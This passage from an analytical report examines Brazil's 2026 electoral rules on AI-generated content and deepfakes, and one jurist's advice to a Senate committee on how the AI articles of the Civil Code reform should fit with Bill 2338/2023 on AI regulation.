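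Pontalti and colleagues also want duties to depend on objective measures such as a platform's number of active users in Brazil. Large platforms and search engines would face annual independent audits and report more often. They set no threshold in the introductory part of the report, leaving the criteria to a technical debate within the TSE's rule-making.

### The rules for 2026

The TSE amended its 2019 rules again, with Resolution 23.755/2026, before the general elections of October 2026. Its judges unanimously approved the new AI restrictions on 2 March, as Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*.

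The main addition is a blackout from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it. During that time, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, according to O Popular (2026). The resolution, as published by the TSE, applies the blackout even to content that meets its other requirements. The blackout is easier to apply than a test of realism or harm and covers the days when a victim has least time to respond, but it also bans harmless, properly labelled content.

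The TSE kept the duty of immediate removal and now requires platforms that sell political promotion to provide a field where advertisers declare their use of AI. The new resolution also expressly bans sexual deepfakes, which Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*. The ban meets the 2024 report's call for specific rules, but it does not make it easier to prove who made an image.

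Penalties can be much heavier than the R$5,000 fines of 2024. In a separate resolution on electoral offences, the TSE (2026) classed unlawful AI content as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, abuse of political and economic power. A minister of the court warned that politicians could lose their mandates for such abuse, according to a July bulletin from the TSE (2026).

The TSE lists the LIA book as reading in its *Tema Eleitoral* guide to AI and elections. This shows that the court knew of the book, but not that the book influenced the rules.

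The definition of a deepfake remained a problem in the run-up to the 2026 elections. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, Coura, Liz and Gomes argued that the existing rules treated similar content inconsistently. They wrote that the distinction between banned deepfakes and permitted AI content no longer worked, because generative AI could now produce a realistic video of a person without any original footage.

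## Advice to the Senate on AI in the Civil Code

Brazil's Senate has been working on rules for uses of AI that electoral rules don't cover, such as putting a dead singer in an advertisement or deciding who gets a loan. The rules are part of Bill 4/2025, a reform of the Civil Code, which governs contracts, property, inheritance and liability between private parties. Junquilho gave her views on the bill's AI articles on 4 December 2025, at the ninth meeting of the temporary Senate committee examining it.

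Senado Federal's *Resultado da 9ª Reunião da CTCIVIL* (2025) lists eight speakers and titles Junquilho's presentation "Código Civil e PL 2338". TV Senado broadcast the hearing live, and the official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), includes remarks not in her slides. Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, the committee's rapporteur, introduced her as a member of the CNJ's working group on AI, a role not mentioned in the short biography in her slides.

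A committee of jurists drafted the reform. The 274-page bill, Senado Federal's *PL 4/2025* (2025), would add a "book", or division, on digital law to the Code, including a short chapter on AI. The chapter's three articles cover how to develop AI systems (2.027-AL), what information people may request about them (2.027-AM), and AI-made images of people (2.027-AN). Junquilho's main concern was how these articles would fit with the AI bill the Senate had already passed.

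### Bill 2338/2023

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, who chairs the Civil Code committee, also proposed Bill 2338/2023. Junquilho divides it into five parts:

1. Principles for AI in general, such as accessibility for people with disabilities.
2. Rights for people whom AI affects, including an explanation of automated decisions.
3. Risk classes. The bill bans uses with "excessive" risk and attaches extra duties to high-risk ones. The European Union's AI Act has four levels, as she pointed out.
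4. Governance measures, such as an assessment of an algorithm's impact.
5. Supervision and liability. The ANPD is the competent authority. Compensation follows existing law: the consumer code where a business deals with a consumer, and the Civil Code elsewhere.

The Senate's AI committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate passed it on 10 December, with four senators on record against it, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The vote shelved seven other bills, including Bill 21/2020, whose rushed passage Junquilho had criticised in her thesis. The Senate also used an urgent procedure for the last stage of its own bill, but by then the committee had met more than 20 times and received almost 200 amendments.

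In March 2025 the bill reached the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee held hearings. According to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), 33.1% of speakers from the second hearing onward came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community.

On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still preparing their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). He had reason to want agreement, because the bill returns to the Senate if the Chamber amends it. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that by mid-July the Chamber had put off the vote until after the October elections. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de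 EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that on 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

### Making the laws fit together

Junquilho told the senators that the challenge was "interoperability", a computing term for the ability of systems to work together. By her count, the Civil Code reform uses the word "digital" 184 times and "artificial intelligence" 11 times. The reform would join the LGPD, the AI bill and a set of measures called Agenda Brasil Digital, which includes more autonomy for the ANPD, a law to protect children online and a bill on competition in digital markets. The Chamber has since passed the digital markets bill, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, published on 3 December 2026.

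She first suggested that the Code's AI provisions follow the same five parts as Bill 2338/2023. The draft has "foundations" but no principles, and she wanted principles added. Adding them could work against her own aim. Christina Aires Corrêa Lima, a lawyer for the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), complained at the hearing that the digital book already repeats principles from the Constitution, the LGPD and Brazil's main internet law, which makes it harder for companies to know what they must comply with. Two lists of AI principles could also become inconsistent when Congress amends one of them. A reference in the Code to the AI law would avoid both problems.

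She also went beyond the Civil Code and proposed adding the development of responsible AI to the list of fundamental rights in Article 5 of the Constitution. As precedent, she cited a recent amendment that added the protection of personal data to that list. This position is sounder than the one in her thesis, because here she asked Congress to create the right instead of assuming that it exists.

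### Duties for developers

Article 2.027-AL requires AI systems to respect personality rights, which protect things like a person's image, name and privacy. It then lists guarantees, starting with non-discrimination. Junquilho would limit this guarantee to "unlawful or abusive" discrimination, as the AI bill does. She explained that engineers call some models "discriminative" because they tell things apart. Victor's document sorter was one of these models.

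A judge is unlikely to confuse the two meanings. The better reason for her change is that lenders and insurers have to distinguish between applicants, and a flat ban could make ordinary risk assessment look illegal. But an applicant who loses out would have to show that the distinction was unlawful or abusive, which is difficult without knowing how the system made it.

The draft guarantees transparency, auditability, explainability, traceability, human supervision and governance for all AI systems. Junquilho would tie these guarantees to the risk classes in the AI law and to what is technically feasible, because nobody can explain how some models reach their results. Tying them to risk is reasonable, because a spam filter needs less scrutiny than a system that allocates benefits. But an exception for technical feasibility could reward a company for choosing an opaque model over one it could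 explain, and her thesis had treated opacity as one of the main problems with AI in the courts. The exception would be safer if it applied only to the form of the explanation, so that a company with an opaque model would still have to give people some account of the decision.

In her slides, she attaches the same note to the whole list, which includes human supervision. She summarizes the AI bill as requiring supervision for high-risk systems and sensitive decisions, so following the bill would narrow the Code's guarantee.

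The draft makes a person or company liable for the full damage. Junquilho asked whether it should name the actors in a system's life cycle, and said each should be fully liable according to its contribution. The CNI's lawyer said this is hard because a court may adapt a general-purpose model, a law firm may build on a similar one, and the fault may lie in the training data at any stage. Junquilho's formula leaves unclear whether a victim could claim the whole loss from one company or would have to work out each company's share.

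Speakers at the hearing disagreed about what the reform already provides. Lilian Cintra de Melo, the Justice Ministry's secretary for digital rights, said the government had deliberately made the AI bill rely on general liability law because it protects people better, and that a special regime in the Code would undo that. Flávio Tartuce, one of the reform's two general rapporteurs, replied that the reform has no specific rule on AI liability and that a claimant would normally have to prove fault, with exceptions. But Osny da Silva Filho, who directs the ministry's consumer protection department, cited a provision that makes "all providers and users of the digital environment" liable without fault. The confusion supports Junquilho's request for clarity, but it also shows a risk in her method. The AI bill refers to the Civil Code for liability, so if the Code refers back to the bill, neither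 text will contain the answer.

Article 2.027-AL ends by requiring "society" to monitor AI in areas that matter for personality rights. Junquilho's slides suggested a stronger role for the ANPD, and in her speech she proposed replacing "society" with the ANPD. Unlike the public, a regulator can investigate and impose penalties. But Brazil could name the ANPD and still keep public scrutiny, which Junquilho had defended in her work on Victor.

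She also told the senators she did not understand the draft's guarantee of "accessibility". The AI bill's wording, which she quotes, makes clear that the term means safe and independent use by people with disabilities.

### Automated decisions: the example of a loan

Under Article 2.027-AM, people who interact with an AI system or are harmed by one have a right to know that they are dealing with AI and how the system works in general. They also have a right to know the criteria for an automated decision that directly influences their rights or significantly affects their economic interests. In her slides, Junquilho recommended adopting the wording of Article 20 of the LGPD, again with limits based on risk and feasibility. She was more tentative in her speech, suggesting "perhaps some adaptation".

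As an illustration, suppose that a bank's software refuses Ana a loan and nobody at the bank looks at her application.

| Law | What Ana could ask for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Civil Code | Notice that she is dealing with AI, a general account of the system and the criteria for the decision | No right to a new decision |
| LGPD, Article 20 | A review of the decision, and the criteria behind it | Covers only fully automated decisions; does not require a human reviewer; protects trade secrets |
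| AI bill | An explanation, plus human supervision if the system is high-risk or the decision sensitive | Not in force; her protection would depend partly on the system's risk class |

Article 20 mentions credit profiles, so Ana has a good claim under it. But if an employee clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the bank could argue that the decision was no longer based solely on automated processing, and she might lose her right to a review. The draft Code does not contain the word "solely", so she would have a better chance of getting at least the criteria under it.

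Replacing the draft with the wording of Article 20 would therefore make the laws more consistent but could leave Ana with less protection. It would be better to keep the draft's wider scope and add the right to a review. A separate consumer bill in Congress may complicate matters further. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the science and technology committee approved the bill, which includes a right to human review of automated decisions, in June 2026.

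### Images of the living and the dead

Article 2.027-AN allows AI-generated images of living people with their consent, and of dead people with their heirs' consent, for lawful purposes. The images must respect the person's dignity and legacy and carry a notice that they are AI-generated. To show the senators how easy such images are to make, Junquilho said she had typed the names of two senators into a generative AI tool and got a picture.

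Junquilho doubted that heirs should be able to consent to the use of a dead person's image at all. Volkswagen had the heirs' permission to use the late singer Elis Regina in an advertisement, but Junquilho asked whether Regina would have liked it. She suggested that the right might be strictly personal and that the law could require people to state their wishes in advance, which she compared to organ donation. Laura Porto, who helped draft the digital book, replied that people could leave instructions in a will, and that if they didn't, their heirs would decide within the limits of the person's legacy. Porto's approach is simpler to administer, but it leaves the decision to relatives who may profit from it.

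Junquilho also wanted the article to address elections, where consent does not make a deepfake lawful. The draft already requires compliance with mandatory law, so the TSE's ban should prevail, though an express reference to the ban would avoid argument in court. On copyright, she recommended following the AI bill to avoid a conflict. That part of the bill was still in dispute in August 2026, when experts and government representatives called for AI rules that protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026).

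She pointed out that the article does not mention sexual deepfakes. They would normally break its rules on consent and dignity, so naming them would add little by itself. Victims need to have the image removed quickly and to find out who made it, and the article provides no way to do either.

Cintra de Melo raised a different objection, to the compulsory AI notice. She expects that most online content will eventually be artificial, at which point it would make more sense to label human content.

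### Whether AI belongs in the Civil Code

Junquilho opened her slides with a more basic doubt about whether it makes sense to separate digital law from the law of the "real" world. She presented this as a general criticism of the reform and did not resolve it. Her advice applied only if the digital book stayed in the reform. Cintra de Melo was firmer, warning that separate rules help companies argue that online services deserve special treatment, even though consumer law already covers them.

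Junquilho had similar doubts about "neurorights", the protection of mental privacy and integrity in Article 2.027-O. She called it brave, "to say the least", to address the subject in the Code, and noted that a proposed constitutional amendment already covered it. She thought the AI bill would fill some of the gap if senators removed the article, because it bans AI that induces people to behave in ways that harm their health. But that ban deals with manipulation, and would not obviously stop a company from collecting data about someone's brain activity without influencing their behaviour.

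The drafters had a good argument for keeping AI in the Code. Porto said that the AI bill sets out how the technology is governed, while the Code protects the person, so rights over one's image belong in the Code. She was wary of adding too much that a special law would cover, but she wanted to expand individual rights. Pedro Zanette Alfonsin, speaking for the Brazilian bar association, thought it dangerous to leave AI to regulators, the CNJ or the courts. A right in the Code could also protect people regardless of a system's risk class, which matters for someone like Ana if the AI law does not treat credit as high-risk.

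Industry had the opposite worry. Lima objected to heavy reliance on fines and to strict liability along the whole chain of companies behind an AI system. She said the AI bill lacks a clear low-risk category. She feared, for example, that a camera that warns truck drivers when they look tired and stores no data would count as high-risk because it analyses faces. Porto answered that the Brazilian risk rules were already much lighter than the European ones.

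The truck camera is a good argument for making the list of high-risk uses precise, but it gives little reason to do without one. Lima herself said that the AI bill was handling the subject well and that industry wanted to be visible in the regulation, not to escape it. She and Junquilho were therefore close on the main question, since both wanted detailed AI rules in the special law. Junquilho called that law excellent and admitted that she was not neutral about it.

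Her approach has a serious timing problem because it makes the Code's guarantees depend on risk classes in a bill that the Chamber may rewrite. Porto asked the senators to reopen the discussion if that happened. Tartuce praised Junquilho's contributions but did not commit to any of her changes. The Civil Code committee's timetable scheduled the general report for 3 June 2026 and set 2 July as the deadline for choosing a vote date, according to IAB Nacional's *Processo de Atualizacao do Codigo Civil* (2025). The committee was still holding hearings on 7 May, according to the Senate's page on another bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 3914, de 2023* (2023), and it is unclear whether it kept to the timetable. If the Code passes before the AI bill, a clause that follows "the logic of risk" in special legislation will refer to a law that does not yet exist.
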